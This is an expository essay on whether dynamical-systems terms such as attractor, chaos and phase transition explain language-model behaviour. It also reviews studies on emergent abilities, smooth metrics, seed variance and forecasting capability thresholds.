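Farid takes fifteen concepts from dynamics, such as fixed point, basin and phase transition, and looks for a counterpart to each in layers, training and generation. A counterpart is "proved" if someone has derived it for a mathematical model of the system, "measured" if someone has observed it in trained networks, and otherwise "conjectured". Farid leaves a combination blank if no study of it turned up. Counting the marks gives this distribution:

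| Mark | Layers | Training | Generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved only | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Measured only | 3 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Proved and measured | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Conjectured | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Blank | 6 | 1 | 4 | 11 |

The dynamical-systems description of training has the fewest gaps because optimisation theory has always dealt with iterated maps. Work on generation is the most recent and consists mostly of measurements.

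One proved result is that gradient descent can settle into a cycle of two values, as the insect population does at r = 3.2, when its steps are slightly too large. Another result, about basins in layer time, comes from measurement. In trained classifiers, the inputs most sensitive to small changes form ridges that separate one class from another, as the border between two basins would. One conjecture is that prompts that lead to repeating text lie in different basins from prompts that don't. This matters because, if it is true, anyone who knew the basins could predict from a prompt where the text would end up.

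"Proved" here means proved for simplified models. When a combination has both marks, the proof and the measurement may concern different things. For fixed points in layer time, for example, the two results don't confirm each other. The proof is that tokens in a simplified network collapse into a cluster, and the measurement is that a few activations in real language models are enormous and nearly the same for every input.

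### Attention as a system of particles

The proof about clusters comes from Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues, whose work Farid summarises. They treat each token as a particle on the surface of a sphere, the layers as time, and attention as a force between particles. In the simplest version, the sphere is a circle, the network has no learned matrices, and the position of token i is an angle ψ_i that changes at the rate

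dψ_i/dt = (1/Z_i) · Σ_j e^(β·cos(ψ_j − ψ_i)) · sin(ψ_j − ψ_i)

where Z_i is the sum of the exponential weights and β sets how strongly attention favours tokens that are already close.

With β = 0, every token has the same weight, and from almost every starting position the tokens converge to a single point. For example, two tokens that start 90° apart are 40° apart after one unit of time, 15° after two and 6° after three. This case is a standard model of how metronomes on a loose board synchronize.

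When β is large, nearby tokens pull on a token much harder than distant ones. If a token has one neighbour 10° away and another token 120° away, the distant token pulls five times as hard as the neighbour when β = 0, but the neighbour pulls more than 300 times as hard when β = 5. With a large β, tokens therefore gather into several local clusters first. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that these clusters can last for an exponentially long time before they merge. A real model may have too few layers for them to merge into one. Geshkovski and colleagues also proved that tokens cluster for many choices of the learned matrices that the simplest version leaves out.

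If tokens in real models did this, a few cluster positions might serve as the kind of summary Krakauer and colleagues ask for. But a complete collapse would make a language model useless, because its later layers would receive the same vector for every token. A working model must avoid this attractor or stop well short of it.

Farid tested the particle theory on GPT-2 by averaging the directions of all the token vectors at each layer. The length of this average is 1 if the vectors all point the same way and close to 0 if they are scattered. In a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters, the length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The theory therefore describes the untrained network much better than the trained one. Farid suggests that the learned matrices and the rest of each layer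 may hinder clustering, as differences in natural speed make it harder for metronomes to synchronise, but hasn't tested this.

### Concept attractors

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) starts from clusters of whole prompts. Chytas and Singh gave Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, questions about four fictional worlds. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" have almost no words in common, but at layer 24 their vectors were close together and far from those of questions about *Star Wars*. Programming languages separated most clearly at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

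Chytas and Singh propose that the layers act as contractions. A contraction is a map that brings every pair of points closer together by at least some fixed factor. Stefan Banach proved that repeating a contraction moves every starting point toward the same fixed point. An iterated function system uses several contractions, and its attractor can be a more complicated set, such as a fractal. Chytas and Singh suggest that each concept has such an attractor.

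In practice, their attractor for a concept is the average of the vectors that its examples produce at one layer. They use these averages to detect a topic or to push the model towards or away from it, without further training.

| Task | Method | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing questions about certain authors | Refuse if the vector is close to an author's average | Overlap with the forbidden answers falls from 98 to 20 in the hardest version | 7 for a method that needs training |
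| Less toxic text | Subtract the toxic average at layer 16 | Toxicity score falls from 72 to 38 | 40 for a method that needs paired examples |
| Translating code | Move from one language's average to another's at layer 19 | Higher quality scores than the rival methods | Another language model gave the scores |
| Describing images | Keep adding the vector from the first step of the description | Fewer invented details | Accuracy on direct questions about the image stays about the same |
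| Making practice data | Perturb the average for an example | A small model trained on the data scores 69% on a reading test | 64% with ordinary random sampling |

These are useful results for such simple methods, but the methods have trade-offs. In the toxicity test, for instance, the overlap score that Chytas and Singh use to check text quality fell from 73 to 61. They tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

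The results don't depend on contraction, however, because an average vector can detect a topic whenever the examples lie close together, whatever the cause. Contraction also doesn't explain why different topics stay separate. All prompts pass through the same layers, so if those layers contracted everything, questions about *Star Wars* and Python would end up in the same place too.

Chytas and Singh avoid this problem by fitting a separate map, V → MV + t, to each concept. They choose the matrix M, the vector t and the number of repetitions so that the map takes a concept's starting vectors to its vectors at the chosen layer. Any tight cluster would pass this test, because if M is zero and t is the cluster's average, a single step takes every starting vector to that average. A good fit is therefore little evidence of anything beyond the cluster itself. For each concept to have a separate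 attractor, the layers would have to draw vectors together within the concept's region and push them apart near its border, as in the toy loss with its ridge between two valleys. Looking for those borders would be a much better test.

Farid's measurements of Pythia, a family of open models with published training snapshots, also count against contraction, which can't magnify a disturbance. For each layer, Farid found the direction in which it stretches a small disturbance most and compared this stretch with the growth of the vectors. In the version with 160 million parameters, the average ratio was about 1.8 before training and nearly 9 afterwards. Successive layers stretch in different directions, which limits the total, but the twelve layers together still magnified a disturbance in the most sensitive direction about a thousandfold, partly because the vectors also grow.

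The Pythia model is one-fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1 8B, and Farid used only eight short prompts. Questions on the same topic may also differ mainly in directions that the layers shrink. The clusters are probably real, but contraction is a doubtful explanation for them.

### Semiotic physics

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes the simulator, which is the model, from the simulacra, which are the characters and scenes in the text it generates. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who posts as Jan K on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, developed this into "semiotic physics", the study of the laws that govern how such text unfolds. The post *a note on semiotic physics* stresses that the text can branch at every token, so one prompt leads to a tree of possible continuations.

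This distinction matters for testing. A commenter on Jan K's post argues that a prompt may produce a character who lies or is bad at mathematics, which reveals little about what the same model could do with another prompt.

Jan K gives the example of a coin simulated by ada, a small OpenAI model that he restricted to two tokens, 0 and 1. Each flip of a fair coin is independent of the earlier ones, but once ada had produced the same token four or five times in a row, it would almost certainly keep repeating it. He calls such a sequence absorbing because the text can't easily leave it.

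His other definitions use the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two nearly identical starting points drift apart. The exponent is λ if the distance between them grows roughly as e^(λn) over n tokens. He calls text with a positive exponent chaotic. Text with a negative exponent is an attractor sequence, because small changes to what came before hardly affect how it continues. His example is ChatGPT's stock reply that it is a language model trained by OpenAI, which it gives to many different attempts to get round its rules.

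Jan K measures these distances with software that turns passages into vectors, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. He acknowledges that this may be circular. The choice of software could also change the answer, because two continuations that are close by one measure of meaning may be far apart by another.

He then tried to prove two general results, and readers found mistakes in both. The first was that the probability of any particular text falls to zero as the text gets longer. This claim fails if a loop strengthens fast enough. Suppose that after n repetitions the chance of another is 1 − 1/(n+1)². The chance that the repetition never stops is then one half. Jan K repaired the claim by assuming that the probability of each next token stays below some fixed limit less than 1.

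The second result, in its revised form, is that the chance of reaching a given token after many steps depends only on the single most likely route to it. This still seems to need another condition. A fair coin lands heads on the hundredth toss with probability one half, but the most likely route to that result has a probability of only 1 in 2^100, and the rest of the one half comes from the very large number of other routes.

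Jan K accepts that semiotic physics can't yet explain why a model writes one text rather than another, and that without a mathematical theory, "introducing vocabulary just begs the question".

### Where the standard theorems stop

Farid also acknowledges that the comparison with ordinary dynamical systems is imperfect, because a language model has between 6 and about 100 layers, whereas attractors and Lyapunov exponents describe what happens after unlimited time. Banach's theorem guarantees convergence to the fixed point only in that limit, and Oseledets's theorem guarantees only in the same limit that the average rate of stretching settles to a definite value. In the insect model at r = 2.9, a disturbance shrinks to 90% of its size each step, so 28% of it remains after twelve steps. A twelve-layer model could similarly have an attractor and never get near it. Farid therefore uses versions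 of these quantities that cover a fixed number of steps.

The rule also changes from layer to layer, because each layer has its own parameters. The usual stability test therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes that the same rule repeats. Suppose one layer sends a pair of numbers (a, b) to (2b, 0) and another sends it to (0, 2a). Applying either layer twice turns any pair into (0, 0), so each looks stable by itself. But if the layers alternate, a disturbance of (1, 0) becomes (0, 2) and then (4, 0), quadrupling every two layers. Some newer models run the same block of layers many times, and the usual test could apply to them. Farid lists cycles in such models as an open problem.

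The difficulty in training is that the data and the step size can change. With a fixed loss and small enough steps, gradient descent lowers the loss at every step until the gradient vanishes, so the parameters can't cycle. With random batches from fixed data and a constant step size, the parameters can settle into a stationary distribution, in which they keep moving but the probability of finding them in any given region stays the same. Neither result holds if the developers switch to different text halfway through, because a step that lowers the loss on the old text may raise it on the new text.

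Generated text only gets longer, so its state never returns to an earlier value. This means that Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which Jan K hoped to use, doesn't apply, because it concerns systems that keep coming back close to where they started. It also rules out applying the standard theorem that a finite Markov chain settles into fixed long-run probabilities if it can get from any state to any other and has no fixed period.

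Farid responds by defining loops and attractors by the recent tokens alone. Jan K goes further and calls the latest token the state, which several readers disputed because the next token depends on everything before it. Both choices are coarse-grainings, like the letters A and B in the four-state chain, so they predict well only if the discarded text makes little difference.

The theorem about finite chains applies again if the program drops the oldest token whenever the text exceeds a fixed length. With GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, there are about 10^4,800 possible states, and at any temperature above zero the model can eventually get from any of them to any other. So in the very long run, the prompt makes no difference and no loop lasts forever. But that could take far more text than anyone will generate, so a useful claim about an attractor in generated text has to include how long the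 text will stay there.

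## The view that dynamical vocabulary can restate "emergent" without predicting more

Dynamical terms have exact definitions, but people can use them as loosely as "emergent". One of Jan K's attractor sequences was ChatGPT's stock reply that it is a language model trained by OpenAI. If the only evidence for the attractor is that ChatGPT keeps giving this reply, calling the reply an attractor doesn't explain why it recurs. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about "emergence".

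Used properly, "attractor" implies that the stock reply recurs, that many other prompts lead to it, and that ChatGPT comes back to it after an interruption. The last two are claims about conversations nobody has seen yet, so they need testing. Without a test, the word fits any outcome. If the conversation stays on the stock reply, we can say the basin is deep. If it wanders off, we can say something pushed it into another basin, and if it never gets there, we can say it started outside.

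A more ordinary explanation would be that ChatGPT learned the wording of the reply when OpenAI trained it to turn down certain requests. If so, the reply should be rare in the same model before that training, a prediction that does not follow from calling the reply an "attractor".

### What chaos rules out

One commenter in an online discussion of language models finds the dynamical view more useful than the usual talk of training and test data, but warns that it comes close to "emergent behaviour", a term the commenter distrusts. The commenter argues that chaotic systems are surprising but still obey definite constraints, and gives the example of the Lorenz system, three equations from a simple model of convection. Their solution never settles or repeats, but it stays within a bounded region.

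The insect map from the first section has the same property. At r = 3.9 the population never settles, and two starting values that differ by a millionth lead to unrelated numbers within a few dozen steps. Yet the formula implies that after the first step the population can't exceed 3.9/4, or 0.975. Once it is between 0.095 and 0.975, it stays there. A year with a population above 0.9 is always followed by one with a population below 0.36. A single counterexample would refute any of these statements.

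These limits come from the formula. Nobody has derived comparable limits for the text a language model writes, and calling the model chaotic doesn't provide them. The commenter also argues that the kind of AI people fear would need a model of cause and effect, which it couldn't build from correlations alone. The claim may be true, but the Lorenz system isn't evidence for it.

A reader of Jan K's post on semiotic physics raises a different problem. Physicists often start with a simple rule and study how it produces complicated behaviour. A language model's rule is already extremely complicated, and the reader suspects that the text it produces over many steps isn't much more complicated. On this view, researchers who want to understand the model should study what happens inside it instead of treating it as a black box and charting its output.

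The reader expects this to change if models do more of their thinking across many tokens, in long chains of reasoning or groups of interacting models. Developers have since trained models such as o3 to reason at length before answering, which weakens the objection. The objection also applies only to people who want to know how a model works. A short description that predicts the text would be useful even if the rule behind it were too complicated to follow.

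### What "phase transition" would require

Krakauer and colleagues doubt that jumps in benchmark scores should be called phase transitions. It isn't clear that a model's abilities have distinct phases. Unlike temperature, which is a single number, "scale" refers to a vast body of interdependent text, a network's changing parameters, or both.

In 2022, one of the PaLM models outperformed GPT-3 on some tasks with slightly less compute. This would not have happened if compute were the only control parameter.

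A system with several control parameters can still have a phase transition. The boiling point of water depends on pressure as well as temperature, so physicists hold one fixed while they vary the other. In the small network that Lavie and colleagues study, sequence length, vocabulary size and noise also shift the boundaries between phases. To make the same claim about a large model, researchers could fix the architecture and the mix of text, then vary one quantity.

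*From Approximation to Emergence* accepts the language of phase transitions only if the order parameter is something other than the score being explained. Otherwise the claim is circular, because a jump in accuracy would be both the phenomenon and the evidence for its cause. One of the book's examples is networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Researchers can track parts of the internal mechanism that does the sum and see them develop before accuracy rises.

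The book also asks that a simplified model "predict a curve, not merely offer an analogy". One curve it recommends comes from finite-size scaling, the theory of how a transition sharpens as a system grows. Near a critical value λ_c of the control parameter λ, the measured ability A in a system of size s should be roughly

A_s(λ) = F((λ − λ_c)·s^(1/ν))

where F is the same curve for every size and ν is a constant. The width of the transition is then proportional to s^(−1/ν).

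Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rise is 0.4 units of λ wide at size 100 and 0.2 units wide at size 400. Quadrupling the size has halved the width, so 1/ν is 0.5, and the width at size 1,600 should be 0.1. Because the first two measurements were used to set 1/ν, only the third tests the claim, and a width that stayed at 0.2 would count heavily against it.

Some researchers have begun to make claims of this more testable kind about grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it succeeds on new ones. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) sorts earlier claims by the type of transition and the diagnostics offered. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) identifies the overall size of the network's weights as a control parameter and measures its effect on the delay. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language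 Models* (2025) notes that not every S-shaped curve is a phase transition and relies on several continuous measures that change together. These joint changes are better evidence than a jump in accuracy, but on their own they don't establish that the change would sharpen with size.

### From emergence to phase transitions in one step

In *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, Marín (2025) cites Wei and colleagues' survey to note that some capabilities appear at certain model scales. Marín begins the next sentence with "This emergence implies phase transitions" and goes on to infer critical phenomena.

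The inference doesn't follow, because an ability that only large models have might develop gradually. Marín also uses "phase transition" in the physicists' sense, unlike the survey he cites, and discusses the power laws that hold near a critical point. He gives no new evidence that this stricter sense applies.

The framework combines an equation from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, which describes how existing elements combine to open up new possibilities, with the claim that language models are non-ergodic. In an ergodic system, the average over one long run equals the average over all the states the system can be in. Marín argues that language models can't be ergodic because earlier tokens affect the odds of later ones. But that isn't enough to rule out ergodicity, since a model that drops its oldest tokens also depends on earlier text, and its prompt still stops affecting its output in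 the very long run.

Marín does state some predictions. One is that "effective dimensionality", the number of independent patterns needed to account for 90% of the variation in a model's attention, should rise suddenly at critical points, where new capabilities should also appear. This is a reasonable kind of claim because it links an ability to a separate measurement. However, none of the predictions gives a critical model size, an exponent or a task that a larger model will master, so nobody could use them to forecast what a model with 3 billion parameters would do.

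The experiments don't vary scale either. Marín tested three models with 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, chosen partly for their similar size. He instead varied the difficulty of high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, with 90 questions each in the easy, medium and hard groups. He assigned questions to these groups by their order in the dataset, which may have little to do with their difficulty.

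GPT-2 XL and OPT both did best on the medium group, with 20% and 9% correct respectively. Marín treats these peaks as support for phase transitions, but guessing on 90 questions would typically score about 25%, give or take about 5 percentage points. Peaks below the guessing rate can't show that a capability has emerged.

Another test is circular. Marín calculates three "constraints" for each model: one from how evenly it spreads its attention, one from its accuracy weighted by its confidence, and one from how much its attention varies. He defines "performance" as a weighted combination of these three numbers plus a small term for their interaction. He then plots performance against the product of the same three numbers and identifies thresholds between 0.07 and 0.10 as phase transitions. Two quantities calculated from the same numbers are often related, whether or not the model has any phases.

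Marín could have run a better test with Pythia, one of the three models, because it belongs to a family with many sizes. He could have used some of them to estimate a critical size, predicted the accuracy on either side of it, and checked those predictions on the rest.

### The same dispute about minds

Cognitive scientists argued about dynamical explanations long before language models existed. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, the philosopher van Gelder (1998) proposed that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", as an alternative to the view that they are a kind of computer. He defended this as an open empirical hypothesis. Critics worried that dynamical models only fit curves to behaviour already recorded.

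The best-known model of this kind does more than that. People who wag their two index fingers in alternation tend to switch to moving them in step when they speed up. In 1985, Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with an equation for the relative phase φ, which is 0° when the fingers move in step and 180° when they alternate:

dφ/dt = −a·sin φ − 2b·sin 2φ

The ratio b/a falls as the movement gets faster. Near 180°, a small deviation changes at the rate a − 4b times its size, so it shrinks only while b/a is above 0.25. Below that value alternation becomes unstable and the fingers fall into step. With a fixed at 1, a deviation shrinks at a rate of 3 when b is 1, but only 0.2 when b is 0.3. Just before the switch, the fingers should therefore recover from a nudge much more slowly and wobble more. Later experiments found both effects.

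The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model like this doesn't explain the behaviour unless its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism that produces it. Relative phase isn't a component of the brain or the hand. Accurate prediction isn't enough for explanation, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it.

Some defenders of dynamical models reply that an explanation needn't describe a mechanism. Zednik (2011) takes a middle position, arguing that researchers sometimes use dynamical mathematics to state general laws and sometimes to describe mechanisms. One of his examples of the second use is an account of how a very simple artificial agent categorizes what it perceives.

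One commentary published with van Gelder's article describes a computer screen showing balls that bounce off one another. The equations for colliding balls are probably the best way to predict the picture, although the computer contains no balls. Someone who wanted to know how the computer draws them would have to study its software or circuits.

Kaplan and Craver are right that predicting a behaviour is different from explaining it, but prediction is often enough. A developer who needs to know when a chatbot will start to repeat itself can use a formula that forecasts this, even if the formula's variables don't match anything inside the model. Stopping the repetition requires knowing which change will work, and a formula that only tracks the behaviour may not help with that. Calling the repetition an attractor, without giving a rule or forecast, doesn't help the developer predict or stop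 it.

### Six questions for two chatbots

Suppose someone connects two copies of a chatbot and lets them talk. After a while they start saying goodbye, and continue for dozens of messages. An observer says they have fallen into a "goodbye attractor". The table lists six questions about this claim, with answers that would make it testable. The numbers are invented.

| Question | A testable answer |
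|---|---|
| Which state, and which time? | Whether the latest message is a farewell, with one step per message |
| Which rule? | The next message is a farewell with probability 0.98 after a farewell and 0.10 after anything else |
| Which measured quantity? | The share of conversations in which the latest message is a farewell |
| Which forecast for a new condition? | If an experimenter replaces a farewell with a question about cooking, 77% of conversations will be on farewells 20 messages later |
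| Which simpler baseline? | The chatbots carry on with whatever subject came up last |
| Which result would refute it? | A share far below 77% |

The forecast comes from the rule. The long-run share of farewells is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 83%. Each message after the interruption multiplies the gap between the current share and the long-run share by 0.98 − 0.10, or 0.88. After n messages, the share is therefore 0.83 × (1 − 0.88ⁿ), which gives 10% after one message, 60% after ten and 77% after twenty.

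The observer had seen only that farewells go on for a long time, which the baseline explains equally well. If chatbots tend to continue with the current topic, they would stick to cooking or football just as firmly. The interruption distinguishes between the two explanations because the baseline implies that the chatbots will keep discussing food.

If the experimenter interrupts 200 conversations, the rule predicts that about 154 will be on farewells after 20 messages. Allowing for chance, the count should usually fall between 142 and 166. A count of 15 would be strong evidence against the attractor claim, however often people had watched the chatbots say goodbye. A count of 120 would refute these probabilities but leave open the weaker claim that conversations return to farewells more slowly.

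The choice of state also needs checking. If only the latest message matters, a run of farewells has a 36% chance of lasting at least another 50 messages, no matter how long it has already lasted. If the chance is higher for runs that have already lasted longer, repetition is making further repetition more likely, as it did with Jan K's simulated coin, and the state would have to include the length of the run.

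Even if the rule passed every test, it wouldn't explain why the chatbots keep saying goodbye. Perhaps each program has to answer every message, and the polite answer to a goodbye is another goodbye. An experimenter could check this by giving the chatbots a way to end the conversation. If the farewells then stopped after one exchange, the figure of 0.98 would have come from the set-up and could not be used to predict how the same chatbots behave when they can leave.

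## Do the jumps survive a smooth measure, and can they be forecast?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo expected most sudden jumps to disappear under a metric that registers gradual progress. Other researchers have since tested this on models they trained themselves, which let them choose the model sizes and save snapshots during training. Some thresholds remained under the smooth metrics they tried. Researchers have also begun to forecast where a threshold will fall, but so far only a short way ahead or in very small models.

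### A threshold in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, defines emergence by training loss instead of model size. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition is useful because size alone can mislead. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters and less compute.

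Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 tests, models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start of training, while scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%.

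The four tests were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese called C-Eval, the English mathematical word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. The shared threshold is less of a coincidence than it looks, because the tests form two similar pairs.

A threshold in the loss implies a threshold in size. If the amount of training text is fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly

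L(N) = E + (N₀/N)^α

where E is the floor for that amount of text, and N₀ and α are constants. The loss reaches a threshold τ when N = N₀·(τ − E)^(−1/α). Wei and colleagues' graphs would then show an ability that only large models have, even though a smaller model could acquire it with more training text.

To test whether the metric caused the jumps, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option. This also stayed at chance until the loss approached 2.2. They also tried the Brier score, which improved earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at the questions. Their version adds up the squared errors for all four options, so lower is better. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, averaging 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, though its answers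 don't depend on the question either. Above the threshold loss, Du and colleagues' models did no better than 0.75.

They suspect that the same thing happened when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored BIG-Bench tasks with the Brier score, and that only the largest model there beat guessing. This is less certain, because they had to infer how the 2023 paper scaled its scores. But *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also reports that thresholds on MMLU and on a test of common sense persist when the metric is the probability of the right answer.

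These results are good evidence against the idea that a smooth metric always removes the threshold. MMLU's 14,000 questions are also enough to detect an accuracy one percentage point above guessing, so little progress on it goes undetected. But the threshold that remains is a bend in the curve, with scores rising gradually once the loss is below 2.2. Du and colleagues also didn't try smooth metrics on the word problems, so the p^L argument may still explain part of that threshold.

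The bend may occur partly because a model must learn to answer multiple-choice questions with a valid option before its knowledge can raise its score. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test in a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the two tests differ because MMLU is harder.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to their models, because loss depends on the training text and on how text is split into tokens. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture on the same sources in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. They also found publicly available models that had the same average loss on a test's own text but different scores on the test. Loss is therefore a better guide than size mainly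 when the training data stay the same.

### Runs that differ only in seed

Most graphs of scores against model size show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small networks at each size on the same task, changing only the seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

The networks trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits, with markers to help them line up the digits, and wrote their answers backwards. They were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that failed nearly all of them.

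As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at one size. Someone who trains only one network at each size will probably get a score close to the most common one and therefore see a jump.

The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores 0%.

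| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Most likely score of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 14% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

If a team trains one model at each size, it has a 74% chance of seeing a single leap from 0% to 90%. The leap is most likely to come between sizes 3 and 4 (a 33% chance), but another team using the same recipe could see it one size earlier (22%) or later (14%). There is also a 26% chance that a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded. Either team might wrongly conclude that the ability requires a particular size, because size only changes the odds of success.

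Exact match could create two groups out of runs that differ only slightly, because it pushes scores on long answers towards 0% or 100%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer, a measure that changes smoothly with the network's probabilities. The runs still fell into two groups. Loss has no upper limit at which poor runs would pile up, so the two groups are good evidence that successful and failed runs really differ.

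They also found a minimum size. For addition, successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers or, in a separate series of fixed depth, two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are parallel units that bring in information from earlier tokens.) The most common score jumped only at larger sizes. Wei and colleagues are right that a task can require a minimum size, but plotting one model per size can overestimate that minimum.

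Larger networks weren't always more likely to succeed. On a counting task, the share of successful runs first fell and then rose as the networks got wider, while the average score of the successful runs rose throughout.

A grammar task shows another way a larger network can do worse. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb instead and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Three-layer networks scored about 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some learned the cruder rule and so scored 0%.

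The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker, because training such a model hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised their last attention layer and output layer, and retrained them on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. All the larger model's runs scored around 25% or better.

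But guessing gives a score of 25%, so a score near 0% means that the model didn't give a valid option. The split therefore mainly separates runs that relearned the answer format from runs that didn't. It shows that seeds can matter in a real language model, but not that they determine whether the model acquires knowledge or reasoning. The split didn't appear in the training loss, whose distribution across runs had a single smooth peak.

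GPT-3's published addition scores come from one model at each size, so they can't show whether a second set of runs would have improved at the same size.

### Why test scores are hard to extrapolate

Ideally, a forecaster would use a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss and then convert that loss into a test score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing results and found that the conversion closely fit a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could also alter the trend completely.

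Some of the other 61% may still be predictable, since a different curve might fit them. But a forecaster has to choose the curve before seeing how the larger models perform, and the simplest choice would be wrong more often than right.

Multiple-choice tests have their own problem, because the way they are scored weakens the link between a model's results and its training compute. In their 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues traced the scoring step by step for five families of models. They began with the probability that a model gives the correct option among everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After they divided it by the total probability of the listed options, as multiple-choice scoring does, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high.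 Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the link further.

For example, suppose three models of increasing size assign probabilities of 2%, 4% and 8% to the correct option in a two-option question, and 1%, 6% and 5% to the wrong one. The correct option's share of the total is then 67%, 40% and 62%, so the second model gets the question wrong and the other two get it right, even though the probability of the correct option doubles each time. A forecaster would therefore also have to predict the probability of the wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for wrong options might be achievable.

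Forecasts can also fail because the small models behind them were badly tuned. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared the results of trying different numbers of training configurations, which varied settings such as the learning rate, on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With the best of 4 configurations at each size, no scaling law for the loss was visible. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were easier to tune, so the same modest tuning effort at every size will make the small models look worse than they could be and distort the trend.

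### Finding a threshold from below it

If every available model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues address this by finetuning the models, that is, training them further on examples of the task. Finetuning lowers the capability a model needs to succeed, and more examples lower this threshold further. The researchers measure how the threshold rises as they use fewer examples, then extend the trend to the handful that would fit in an ordinary prompt.

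For each number of examples, they describe the scores by

score = B + A·max(τ − L, 0)

where L is the model's loss before finetuning, τ is the threshold, B is the score of models that haven't reached it, and A is how fast the score rises beyond it. They then assume that the threshold depends on the number of examples D:

τ(D) = k·(log D)^a + C

where k, a and C are constants that they fit to the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1 and the threshold is at a loss of 2.5 with 4,096 examples, 2.4 with 1,024 and 2.3 with 256. Each fourfold cut in the examples lowers the threshold by 0.1. Getting from 256 examples to 4 takes three more cuts, so the forecast is that models will start to succeed with an ordinary prompt at a loss of 2.0.

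Snell and colleagues tried this on MMLU, GSM8K, and two other tests, one of common sense and one of grammar. Their best estimates were within 0.1 of the true thresholds and often much closer. In some cases, they only needed models trained with a quarter of the compute required to reach the threshold.

An error of 0.1 in the loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Under the Chinchilla law, if developers split compute optimally between parameters and text, the loss above the floor falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15. For a model 0.5 above the floor, lowering the loss by 0.1 would take about four times as much compute. In that case, the largest errors, measured in compute, would be about as big as the longest lead.

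The researchers also knew that larger models had already passed all four thresholds, so they were testing the method on known outcomes. The method needs examples of the task, often at least a few hundred, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test. To forecast a dangerous ability, a developer would have to collect examples of it and deliberately train a model on them.

### Forecasts made in 2026

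In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) forecast language models' scores with a small neural network instead of a fitted formula. The network learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It makes forecasts for a new model from the model's scores in the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens.

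Over 66 tests, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. The standard S-shaped curve, which converts average loss into a score, was off by an average of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network also gives a range for each score, and ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time.

Looking at individual tokens helped because an average can hide a change in a few of them, as Ganguli and colleagues had argued. In 2025, Ge and colleagues applied the same idea by giving more weight to the tokens most relevant to a test. They used the weighted loss to predict larger models' scores from smaller models in the same series, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

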